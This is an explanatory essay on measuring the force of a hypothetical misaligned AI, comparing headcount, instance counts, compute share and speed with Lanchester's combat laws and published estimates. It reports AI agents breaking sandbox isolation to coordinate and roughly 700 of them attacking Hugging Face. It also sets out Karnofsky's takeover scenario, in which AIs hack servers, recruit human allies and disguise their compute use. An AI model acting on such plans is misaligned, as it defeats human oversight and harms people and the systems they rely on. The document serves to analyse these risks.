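# How to measure the size of a misaligned AI's force: headcount, capability, compute share and control of machines

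## What a soldier count measures, and how it entered arguments about AI

A force ratio is the size of one side in a conflict divided by the size of the other. Armies and historians traditionally measure size in soldiers, so a garrison of 2,000 facing 6,000 attackers has a force ratio of one to three. Force ratios have also entered arguments about how large a force a misaligned AI would need to take control of the world from humans. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

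Soldiers are easy to count, but an AI system has none, and four terms describe what it has instead. An AI model is a trained program, stored as a very large file of numbers, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own thread of activity. A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic these models use. One model can run as a single instance or a great many, at different speeds, depending on the chips available, so the size of an AI system could mean several things.

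### A few hundred Spaniards

The question of how to measure an AI's force draws on the Spanish conquest of the Americas. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, presented that conquest and a Portuguese campaign of the same period as precedents for AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and set out to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Two years later he took its capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting after promising to come in peace, and gave orders through his captive for months. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a Portuguese plan to capture the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

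Kokotajlo writes that he is not a historian, and his summaries rely on Wikipedia. In each ratio, the number of Spaniards is more certain than the number they are compared with. He gives the Aztecs 80,000 to 300,000 warriors in the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, which is 160 to 600 for each of the 500 men who landed with Cortés, though he puts those men at about a thousandth of the city's troops. The empire's whole population outnumbered them by more than 5,000 to one. These ratios leave out the 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors who fought beside Cortés at the end.

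Three commanders from one corner of Europe overpowered far larger societies within a few decades, and dozens of others followed them with lesser successes. Kokotajlo thinks this pattern is too much to put down to luck or individual genius. He also sees no long list of failures to set against it, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. Technology explains part of the pattern, but armoured men could still die, gunpowder ran short, and in several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home. He guesses, while admitting he is not an expert, that the missing factor is skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing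 ports along the coast of Africa.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world even if it starts with a minuscule fraction of the world's resources and power, has only somewhat better technology and cunning, knows very little about its target, and is disunited. As an example of disunity, Cortés had to break off his campaign to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own, which had come to arrest him. A small AI might therefore take over in mildly favourable circumstances without godlike inventions. Better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, hacking and persuading people might be enough. Kokotajlo also suggests a different picture of the conflict, in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

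Kokotajlo says these cases are at most suggestive and prove nothing about AI, and his readers soon objected that smallpox accounted for much of the conquerors' success. It is also unclear what "small" means here. The first handicap he describes concerns resources and power, and he illustrates it with troop numbers for the conquistadors but gives no equivalent measure for an AI. Whether a given AI is in the position of Cortés, a single scout or the Aztec army depends on what one counts, so it helps to know what a soldier count measures in the case where it works best.

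### Lanchester's two laws

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester gave the standard mathematical account of how numbers decide a battle. He first published the theory as magazine articles in the autumn of 1914, and he based it on a contrast between ancient and modern fighting.

When soldiers fight with swords and shields, each man usually faces one opponent. A general who brings twice as many soldiers to part of the field gains little, because the extra men wait behind the fighting line. If two armies of 1,000 equally skilled men meet, it makes no difference whether they all fight at once or one army first attacks half of the other with its full force. The attacking army loses 500 men destroying that half, which leaves 500 against 500.

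Firearms change this. When everyone can shoot at anyone in range, the larger side brings all its guns to bear, and each soldier of the smaller side comes under more fire than he can return. Lanchester wrote the situation as a pair of equations. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers that two forces still have. Let a be the number of B's soldiers that one soldier of A puts out of action per hour, and let b be the number of A's soldiers that one soldier of B puts out of action per hour. Then

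dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses men at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it and how good they are. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes time and leaves dA/dB = bB/aA, or, after multiplying across, aA·dA = bB·dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

This difference stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, force A can never fall to zero, so A wins. If it is negative, B wins, and if it is zero, the two forces are evenly matched. The fighting strength of a force is therefore the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

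The linear law covers fighting in which concentration brings no such advantage. In hand-to-hand combat the number of men actually fighting is about the same on both sides, whatever the size of the armies behind them. Something similar happens when each side shells an area without aiming at anyone in particular: a larger force fires more shells, but it also puts more bodies in the way of the enemy's. Both rates of loss then contain the product of the two numbers:

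dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The product cancels in the division, and what stays constant is aA − bB. Strength is quality multiplied by number, with no square.

If 500 soldiers fight 50,000, the smaller force breaks even under the linear law when a × 500 equals b × 50,000, so each of its soldiers must be 100 times as good as an enemy soldier. Under the square law it breaks even when a × 250,000 equals b × 2,500,000,000, so each must be 10,000 times as good. If the soldiers on both sides were equally good, the smaller force would inflict 500 casualties before being wiped out in a series of duels, but only two or three in a square-law battle. If its soldiers were 100 times as good, the duels would end in a draw, while the square-law battle would still destroy the smaller force and cause about 250 casualties in the larger one.

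Numbers count twice under the square law because each soldier both shoots and draws fire away from his comrades. Fighting quality is therefore worth less when it is concentrated in fewer soldiers. Lanchester illustrated this with a machine gun that does the work of sixteen rifles. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, not the 63 or so that dividing by sixteen would suggest. Because the enemy has only a quarter as many men to aim at, each gunner draws four times as much fire as a rifleman would and survives a quarter as long. In that time he does the work of four riflemen instead of sixteen.

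Commanders' choices partly determine which law applies. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat and to indirect fire such as shelling, and the square law to direct aimed fire, but troops can move from one condition to the other within a battle. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners against 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every gunner and must lose the battle. If they charge to close range, they win even if they lose half their men on the way, because 600 squared is more than sixteen times 100 squared.

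A small force has the opposite interest, and in *Lanchester combat models* (2005) the mathematician Niall MacKay worked out two ways it can avoid the square law. First, a force that must fight in N equal parts, one after another, has only one Nth of its strength. If the 500 could meet the 50,000 in a hundred separate groups of 500, the quality they need would drop from 10,000 times their enemies' to 100 times, the same as under the linear law. Second, a small and vastly superior force may be surrounded by targets, so that its soldiers always have someone to shoot at while most of the enemy cannot get into a position to fire. If the 500 soldiers have 1,000 times the quality of their enemies, a tenth of what the square law requires, then by MacKay's equations the 50,000 are down to about 340 when the 500 are down to 250. From there the small force wins under either law.

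### How well the laws match recorded battles

If one law of combat held reliably, we could at least use the ratio of soldiers to calculate how much quality the smaller force needs to match the larger one. Such laws have a poor record, and the best-known success shows why even a good fit proves little.

That success came from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, which J. H. Engel matched to the square law in 1954, judging the fit by eye. In a 2022 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal repeated the fit by computer, trying billions of settings. He scored each curve by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The best square-law curve reached 0.994 and the best linear-law curve 0.903. However, a broad range of other exponents also scored above 0.99, so the data do not single out the square law. The data are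 also much thinner for the Japanese side. The Americans recorded their casualties daily, but the only usable Japanese figures are 21,500 men at the start and roughly none at the end.

The fitted values matter more for AI than the scores do. On Stymfal's square-law curve, each Japanese defender put opponents out of action at about five times the rate of each American. On his linear-law curve, the two rates are almost identical. The same casualty returns therefore imply either a fivefold advantage in quality or almost no advantage, depending on which law one chooses beforehand. Anyone who infers the conquistadors' superiority from their victories, and then asks whether an AI could match it, faces the same ambiguity and has no daily casualty returns to work from.

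Lanchester's laws fit other campaigns less well. Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), found that neither law described the German offensive of 1944 and the battle that followed. Hartley and Helmbold, in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (1995), found that data from the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit the square law with constant coefficients. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports negative R² values for the square law in the 1943 tank battle of Kursk, meaning that the law predicted losses less accurately than a simple average would have. *Combat Models and Historical Data* likewise found that the laws had limited applicability to the American Civil War. Even in air combat, for which Lanchester intended his theory, Horwood, MacKay and Price found a persistent asymmetry between attack and defence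 rather than the square law when they examined several campaigns for the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*.

The Dupuy Institute, which built much of the data, gives the harshest verdict. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), its director, the military historian Christopher Lawrence, lists nine tests on ground combat and concludes that none established the square law and none really established the linear law either. The studies he lists are a little less uniform than that. Stymfal's literature review includes work on the Ardennes and Kursk in which the linear law came out best, although another study of the same two battles found that no basic law fitted well or consistently beat the others. The Dupuy Institute also reports that the relation between force ratios and casualty ratios looks much the same for battles of 1600 to 1900 as for battles of 1904 to 1991, and takes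 this as evidence against Lanchester's contrast of ancient and modern war. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because soldiers already carried muskets in 1600, whereas Lanchester's ancient warriors carried swords.

MacKay expects the square law to fit battle data poorly. The law describes uninterrupted, tactically blind slaughter, and nobody keeps good daily records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they tend to describe many small engagements added together. This is a fair point, but it also means that few battles could ever confirm the law. MacKay says the law's lasting use is to make students of tactics think about the conditions in which a battle takes place.

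Some analysts have estimated the exponent from battle records instead of assuming it is one or two. MacKay describes a general form in which strength is quality multiplied by number raised to some power, and he quotes Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies a power of 0.7. On that estimate, 500 soldiers would need to be only about 25 times as good as 50,000 to break even. The same headcount ratio therefore requires a quality advantage of 25, 100 or 10,000, depending on whether the exponent is 0.7, one or two, and the evidence does not settle which is right. At Iwo Jima, 73,000 Americans landed against 21,500 defenders, a ratio of about 3.4 to one, so applying any exponent from that battle to a ratio of a hundred to one is a guess.

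### What comes with each soldier

Lanchester expected readers to find this kind of arithmetic absurd because it leaves out morale, leadership and luck. He answered that military authorities and newspapers compared armies by headcount all the time, and that anyone who does so has already accepted mathematics in a special case. His point holds, and headcount is a usable measure of strength because each soldier has one mind, one body and one working pace, is roughly interchangeable with the next, and is slow to replace. In an AI system, these properties don't come together in fixed proportions.

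The mathematics depends most on the link between mind and body. MacKay found that the strength of a force mixing strong and weak units is its total firepower multiplied by its total number of units. (Lanchester had proposed a different rule, which MacKay says is wrong.) For identical riflemen, both factors are proportional to headcount, so strength is proportional to headcount squared. The same formula applies to the machine-gunners. 250 gunners have the firepower of 4,000 riflemen and offer 250 targets, so they are as strong as 1,000 riflemen, because 4,000 times 250 equals 1,000 times 1,000.

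Lanchester's equations use a single number for each side, which determines the losses that side inflicts and falls as the enemy shoots back. No single quantity does both for an AI. Its ability to harm an opponent depends on its instances and on the machines, accounts or people that carry out its instructions, but the opponent can mostly destroy only other things, such as chips, power lines, data centres and some drones. Shooting down a drone leaves the instance that steered it unharmed, and switching off an instance leaves the model's file intact wherever a copy exists.

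The constants a and b in Lanchester's equations include working pace. He could treat them as fixed because people aim, march and tire at broadly similar rates, so a difference in pace between two armies came mainly from their weapons, which he could compare. But the speed of an AI instance depends on the model, the chips and how the operator shares out the chips. Without that speed, a count of instances doesn't measure how much work they can do, just as a count of workers doesn't without their hours.

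Nobody argues over the unit for counting soldiers because soldiers are interchangeable. MacKay shows that counting an army in soldiers, sections of ten or companies doesn't change the predicted winner. Counting in sections divides the number of units by ten, but each unit has ten times the firepower and takes ten times as long to destroy, so both sides of the comparison shrink by the same factor. This works because a section is little more than ten soldiers. MacKay adds that a group which fights better together than its members would separately already strains the combat model. Ten instances of one AI model may be worth much less than ten independent minds if they all make the same mistake, and the amount of thinking one instance does in a day isn't fixed.

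Replacement is the last part of the bundle. Lanchester's basic equations leave out reinforcements, which is reasonable for a single battle because an army cannot raise and train new men in an afternoon. Modellers of longer fights have to add them, as Engel and Stymfal did for Iwo Jima, with 6,000 Americans on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. An operator with idle chips can start or stop AI instances quickly, but adding chips is slower because a factory has to make them. A count of instances on one day may therefore be a poor guide to the next day's number, unlike a count of Cortés's men.

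Military writers met a milder form of this problem when machines first joined armies. Lanchester counted men in land operations, gun batteries in artillery duels, capital ships at sea and aeroplanes in the air. When he tried to work out how many aircraft an army needed by matching one aeroplane against one cavalryman, Major-General Sir David Henderson objected in the preface to the same book. Henderson wrote that a single aeroplane took up the services of about twelve officers and men and cost more than twenty horses. He advised asking first what services the aircraft should perform, then how much of the available resources those services justified, and he wanted the final decision to rest "on relative value, not on relative numbers". Armies later developed scores that weigh weapons and units together, instead of relying on headcount. The problem was milder in Henderson's time because every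 aeroplane of 1916 carried at least one human pilot, who worked at a human pace.

### The candidates, and three tests for them

Once the bundle is apart, each piece of it suggests a measure of its own. Arguments about AI takeover draw on six:

- the number of instances that run at the same time;
- speed, meaning how fast each instance works compared with a person;
- capability, meaning which tasks the system can complete and how reliably, whatever the number of copies;
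- compute share, the fraction of the world's AI computing power that one side can use;
- the share of productive cognition, the mental work by people or machines on which the economy runs;
- control of actuators, the machines that turn a command into a physical effect, such as robots, drones and valves.

A measure that is to stand in for the number of soldiers has to pass three tests.

1. Can one count the quantity without making an arbitrary choice?
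2. Does doubling it roughly double something that decides the conflict?
3. Can one place both sides on the same scale?

The soldier count sets the standard that a replacement has to meet. It does well on the test of counting, but it needs a convention for whether to include support troops such as drivers, clerks and mechanics. MacKay estimates that the Allies in the Ardennes had about 0.8 support troops for every fighting soldier and the Germans about 0.5, so counting only fighters gives a different ratio between the armies than counting everyone in uniform. In a simple version of his model, where each fighter's effectiveness rises in proportion to the support behind him, a force is strongest when half of it is support troops. Still, in such cases the choice of convention changes an army's count by at most a factor of two, and both armies can be counted the same way.

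The soldier count gives mixed results on the test of doubling, even in war. Doubling the number of soldiers doubles strength under the linear law, quadruples it under the square law, and multiplies it by about 1.6 on Hartley's estimate. These figures apply to battles of attrition, which were only part of what happened in Mexico and Peru. Pizarro gained control of the Inca emperor through a false promise and an ambush, and nobody can say that 336 Spaniards at that meeting would have been twice as likely to succeed as 168. Kokotajlo gives diplomacy much of the credit for all three conquests. The force ratio entered arguments about AI through these conquests, even though it was a poor predictor of their outcomes.

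Headcount's main strength in comparing human armies is that it puts both sides on a common scale, but it provides no common scale when one side is an AI. Spaniards and Aztecs differed in weapons, tactics and resistance to disease, but a historian can still divide one side's headcount by the other's. A misaligned AI would have a headcount of zero, even if it commanded thousands of drones. Counting AI instances instead would put a human defender at zero, unless that defender ran AI systems too.

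## The number of instances

The closest equivalent to headcount for an AI system is the number of instances running at one moment. Like soldiers in an army, instances are separate and can be in many places. But counting them requires a rule for what makes one copy, and the choice of rule can change the count a hundredfold.

### What counts as one copy

Instances are hard to count because of the way companies run models. A group of chips holds the model's file in memory. To answer a message, the chips read the conversation so far and write the reply one token at a time. They store intermediate results for every token they have read in a cache, to avoid repeating the work. Each conversation has its own transcript and cache, but many conversations share the same chips and file at once.

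One option is to count conversation threads, each with its own transcript. Another is to count agents, meaning instances that have tools and a goal and act over many steps without a new instruction for each. An agent then counts as the same copy as long as it keeps its own memory, even if it fills one thread and continues in another from its notes. A third option is to count an agent and the helpers it starts as one, because they all work toward the same goal.

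The three rules agree when one person has one conversation, but they disagree in ordinary situations, such as when a user stops replying. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a simple chatbot service in which the server frees the space it was using once the reply is complete, then recalculates the whole conversation when the next message arrives. No chip is working on the thread during the pause, so it counts as zero running threads but one stored thread. Counting stored threads would let a company add millions of copies by buying disks. An agent with its own memory remains one copy throughout the pause. An agent that has handed out its work may also pause until its helpers report back, and a count of running threads would then leave out the agent in charge.

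A count of AI instances needs a rule for short-lived copies, which a count of soldiers does not. Suppose an agent starts 100 helpers, each of which searches one document for a minute and reports back. Counting threads gives 101 during that minute and one afterward, or an average of 1.2 over an eight-hour day. Counting only copies with their own memory gives either one or 101, depending on whether a helper's notes qualify as memory if they last only a minute. Counting an agent and its helpers as one copy gives one, even if the agent starts 10,000 helpers.

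Counting hardware does not avoid these puzzles, because copies do not each have their own chips. In *Where is the Mind?*, a paper on which part of an AI system, if any, could be a mind, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain that several chips often share the work of one conversation, and successive messages may go to servers in New York, Texas and California. A single chip also works on many conversations in parallel. A thread that runs on eight chips is one copy under all three rules, and a chip that handles 50 threads is running 50 copies. A service may also switch models in the middle of a conversation. On one of the views Beckmann and Butlin defend, each model then counts as a separate individual, while the philosopher David Chalmers counts the whole thread as one individual.

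In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (2026), Derek Shiller, a philosopher at Rethink Priorities, observes that a human brain is dedicated to one mind, whereas today's leading AI systems have no physical parts that belong to one system in this way. In an earlier paper, *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), he considers a cluster of chips that interweaves the calculations for many chat replies. Suppose that the calculation for one reply would produce a conscious mind if it ran alone. Shiller finds it coherent to hold either that the cluster contains many minds or that it contains at most one, and he sees no clear way to decide between these positions. Consciousness has no direct bearing on military strength, but his argument suggests that inspecting the chips may not settle how many copies of an AI there are.

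To get a number, Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the convention of counting interfaces as users see them, so one model on one cluster that provides conversation for a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred. Shiller also considers estimating the number of basic computations, which avoids the question of identity, but the resulting number then has to be interpreted. Counting individuals, he estimates hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a 95% interval that covers several orders of magnitude. In his median case, most of them would be virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. He expects demand for these products to limit the number more than chip supply. Counting digital minds this way is sensible for asking how many AI systems might deserve moral consideration, but it would overstate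 a misaligned AI's force, much as a country's population overstates the size of its army.

### The agents of July 2026

A real incident gives a firmer count. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent was a single run in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent staff to OpenAI to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated on a shared message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

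The count is informative because each run left a separate record. The attackers made up more than half of the agents on the board, but only a few per cent of the agents that OpenAI had launched. An estimate that counted every running copy as part of one hostile force would have been too high by a factor of 30 or more. The number of agents also seems to have mattered, since METR found that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked their own task by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

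Neither figure is an exact count of the agents active on a given day. The 1,200 is a total over several days, during which OpenAI launched agents in batches and many runs ended. The 700 is closer to a one-day count, because the great majority of agents using the board on the afternoon of 11 July were taking part. METR adds that its data leave out a small part of the communication, and that some agents used other, less important boards. The agents ran on several different models, so they weren't interchangeable, and the count doesn't measure how fast or how well each of them worked.

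The figures also don't fit well under the rule that counts an agent with its helpers. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. But it had not started those agents, so it is unclear whether to count a single team, several teams or 1,200 individuals. The organising agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts", which suggests that 1,200 similar agents may be equivalent to fewer than 1,200 different ones.

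### Karnofsky's argument from population size

Most published figures for AI populations are estimates of capacity, calculated by dividing a stock of computing power by the amount one copy or one worker would use. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky based his argument that AI could take over on such a calculation.

Karnofsky supposes that a company builds, around 2036, a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He doesn't assume that it is far more intelligent than any human, as many writers on takeover do. Using a framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he measures computing work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions. In his example, training the system takes 10³⁰ FLOP and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing power used for training could therefore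 run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

Copies of an AI that can do skilled work can earn money to rent more chips, and they can research ways to run more copies on the same chips, so their population might soon reach billions. Karnofsky concludes that human-like skills, hostile aims and a population comparable with humanity's would together make "a civilization-level problem". He compares this to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet.

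Karnofsky answers the objection that people could switch off the servers. The AIs might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. A fairly modest amount of property that is safe from shutdown could house a very large population of AIs. Others object that many companies and governments would have AI systems, so no single one could prevail. Karnofsky replies that these systems would not keep one another in check if they share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate.

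Karnofsky's argument depends more on growth and coordination than a reader might expect from its opening figure of 300 million AI copies. At the start, those copies would face about five billion people of working age, so humans would outnumber them by about 16 to one. If only a few per cent of the copies turned hostile, as in July 2026, humans would outnumber the hostile ones by several hundred to one. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humanity and postpones the question of why they would.

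Karnofsky's figure expresses an amount of work in units of people. He notes that the company might run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, and claims only that their total productivity would at least match that of several hundred million human-like copies. The figure also assumes a running cost ten times lower than the central estimate in Cotra's report. With the central estimate and the same training run, the result is about 30 million copies. However, Karnofsky says that using the report's central assumptions throughout, with human-level AI arriving later, would give a larger population than his.

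Finally, the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the company took to train the system. If training took a year, 300 million years of running time works out to about 300 million copies running at once on the company's chips. If it took 100 days, the company must have had more chips, and they could run more than a billion copies.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. A single system might hack enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more chips until it had a huge number of copies. The number of instances on the first day would then be a very poor measure of the danger, and the amount of computing power for sale would be a better one.

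### Dividing a company's output by a working day

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried a similar calculation for an existing company, OpenAI. It estimated how many human-equivalent workers the company could deploy with its chips on tasks that AI can already do. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity needed to do what one person does in a working day.

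Epoch first estimated OpenAI's daily output of tokens in two ways. The first used press reports to put the company's chips for running models at about 480,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Allowing for the large share of time that chips spend waiting, this comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. OpenAI's model GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second estimate, based on usage, is similar. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed average of 4,000 tokens each, and outside developers' use of the model adds perhaps a quarter to that, which makes about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch's combined median is 19 trillion tokens a day.

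The next step is to convert tokens into an equivalent number of workers. Epoch assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, assuming that a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought. Using typing speed instead, perhaps 50 words per minute, would give almost 600 million workers.

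Epoch's second method uses the number of tokens AI models need to complete tasks. METR has measured how long people take to do a set of software tasks that it also gives to AI models. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so matching a person's eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by those figures gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining both methods, Epoch estimates a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

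Epoch compares its result with an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of the human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10²⁵ FLOP a day is enough for about 100,000 brains. Epoch says this is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times larger. Part of the gap arises because the calculation assumes the brain works around the clock. With the eight-hour day Epoch uses elsewhere, the same chips would match about 350,000 brains, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20. The brain's computing power is itself highly uncertain.

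The 7 million figure is not a count of instances. Epoch says it glossed over how fast the models run, and without that speed we can't tell how many threads were producing the 19 trillion tokens. Epoch also warns that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million employees, because AI can't do many tasks however much computing power it uses.

### Counting agents by the chips that could run them

A year later Epoch estimated the number of agents directly. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and whose scarcity limits how many chips manufacturers can make. It then calculates how many GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip, that memory would supply. The full estimate converts chips to agents using tests of how well chips serve models and the cost of running an agent for an hour.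 According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, the most capable available, or billions on efficient open models, whose files anyone can download.

Li and Bye write that this population could easily log more hours than all US knowledge workers do today. Delays in building data centres could postpone this. An hour logged by an agent may also not equal an hour of a person's work, since an agent may finish in minutes a task that takes a person a day, or spend a day failing at it.

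The number of agents a chip can run depends on what the agents are doing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the capacity of the world's AI chips to serve agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026), the calculation assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Serving agents therefore depends on the chips' memory and the links between them as well as their arithmetic. When Epoch checked the calculation against an actual model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput, so an agent count based on the prediction would have been about double the true number for that model.

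AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company could run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing power. Each copy would think at 500 words per second, 50 times as fast as a person, so together they would do as much thinking as 50 million people. This assumes that a person thinks at 10 words per second. At Epoch's slower rate of 380 words per minute, the same copies would equal about 79 million people.

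A personal blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimates that all the world's chips could support 6.8 million digital employees, almost the same as Epoch's number for OpenAI alone. It also estimates that they could produce as much code and documents as 68 million to 680 million humans, but would be no faster than people at tasks that involve clicking through ordinary software. The estimate is rough, but it shows that the number of copies is a poor guide to their output unless one also knows the task.

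### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What is divided | Share of one copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ FLOP, the training run of a future human-level AI | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | About 300 million copies for a year |
| Epoch AI, 2025, by thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens a day from OpenAI | 240,000 tokens a day | About 80 million workers |
| Epoch AI, 2025, by timed tasks | 19 trillion tokens a day from OpenAI | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million workers |
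| Epoch AI, 2025, by the brain | 10²⁵ FLOP a day from OpenAI's chips | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 100,000 workers |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | One copy at 50 times human speed | About 1 million copies |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Chips made with memory shipped 2025 to 2027 | One agent on a frontier model | 33 to 171 million agents |

Karnofsky's figure of 300 million is higher than Epoch's 7 million mainly because he assumes a much larger stock of chips. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day comes to about 3.7 × 10²⁷ a year, and Karnofsky's imagined company has about 270 times as much. The gap in headcount is smaller than that because each of his copies uses 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, about six times the 1.4 × 10¹⁸ that Epoch's figures imply for each worker.

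Epoch's estimates of 80 million and 100,000 use the same chips on the same day and differ only in how much compute they assign to a person's work. The higher estimate uses the compute needed to generate as many words as a person thinks in a working day, which is 240,000 tokens, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The lower one uses the compute needed to imitate a brain, which at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 24 hours, nearly 700 times as much. The timed tasks are a better guide to force than either estimate because they compare finished work, but they cover only software.

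Epoch's 2025 and 2026 estimates differ in both hardware and unit. The earlier figure covers the chips that one company used for running models, and the later one covers three years of the world's production. The earlier estimate defines a worker as a quantity of output, while the later one counts any agent the chips keep running. Even with fixed hardware, the owner can change the number by reallocating chips. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its chips for running models and the rest for training and experiments. Using all its chips to run models would raise the count from 7 million workers to about 16 million.

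Replacing frontier models with cheaper ones raises the count from 171 million agents to billions. This is a serious problem for using the count as a measure of strength, because an operator gets the largest population by choosing less capable models.

### How the count does on the three tests

Instances are hard to count because no rule for what counts as one copy is clearly right. Once METR had settled on one run in one sandbox, it could count agents about as well as an army counts men. But including support troops at most doubled an army's count in the Ardennes, while including an agent's helpers can multiply the count by 100 or more, and there is no upper limit on the number of paused threads.

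Doubling the number of instances may achieve very little if the chips stay the same, because each instance mostly runs more slowly. If the operator doubles the chips as well, the amount of work doubles, though extra copies of one model may repeat each other's mistakes. Extra instances help most when a job divides into many separate parts, as was partly the case in July 2026, when dozens or hundreds of agents at a time pursued different lines of research and shared the results.

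Counting human-equivalent workers puts AIs and people on a common scale better than counting instances does, but only for tasks that AI can do, and the ratio of AI workers to people depends heavily on which people you count. Epoch's 7 million digital workers are 700 times the staff of the leading AI companies, which it puts at around 10,000, but only about 1/700 of Karnofsky's five billion people of working age.

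## Speed, and how it trades against number

The owner of a fixed set of chips can run many slow instances or fewer fast ones. Serving speed is the number of tokens per second that the chips produce for one instance, and throughput is the number they produce per second for all instances together. On real chips, throughput stays the same only within limits as the owner trades number for speed, so number and speed are not fully interchangeable. They are also useful for different things in a conflict.

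### How one rack serves many instances

An AI chip keeps a model's weights, the numbers in its file, in memory beside the small processing units that do the arithmetic. To produce a token, the chip has to move the weights to those units, which takes the same time whether one instance is waiting for a token or a thousand are. Operators therefore group requests into a batch, so that at each step the chips read the weights once and produce one token for every instance in the batch. The chips still have to do some separate arithmetic for each instance and read its cache, or stored context.

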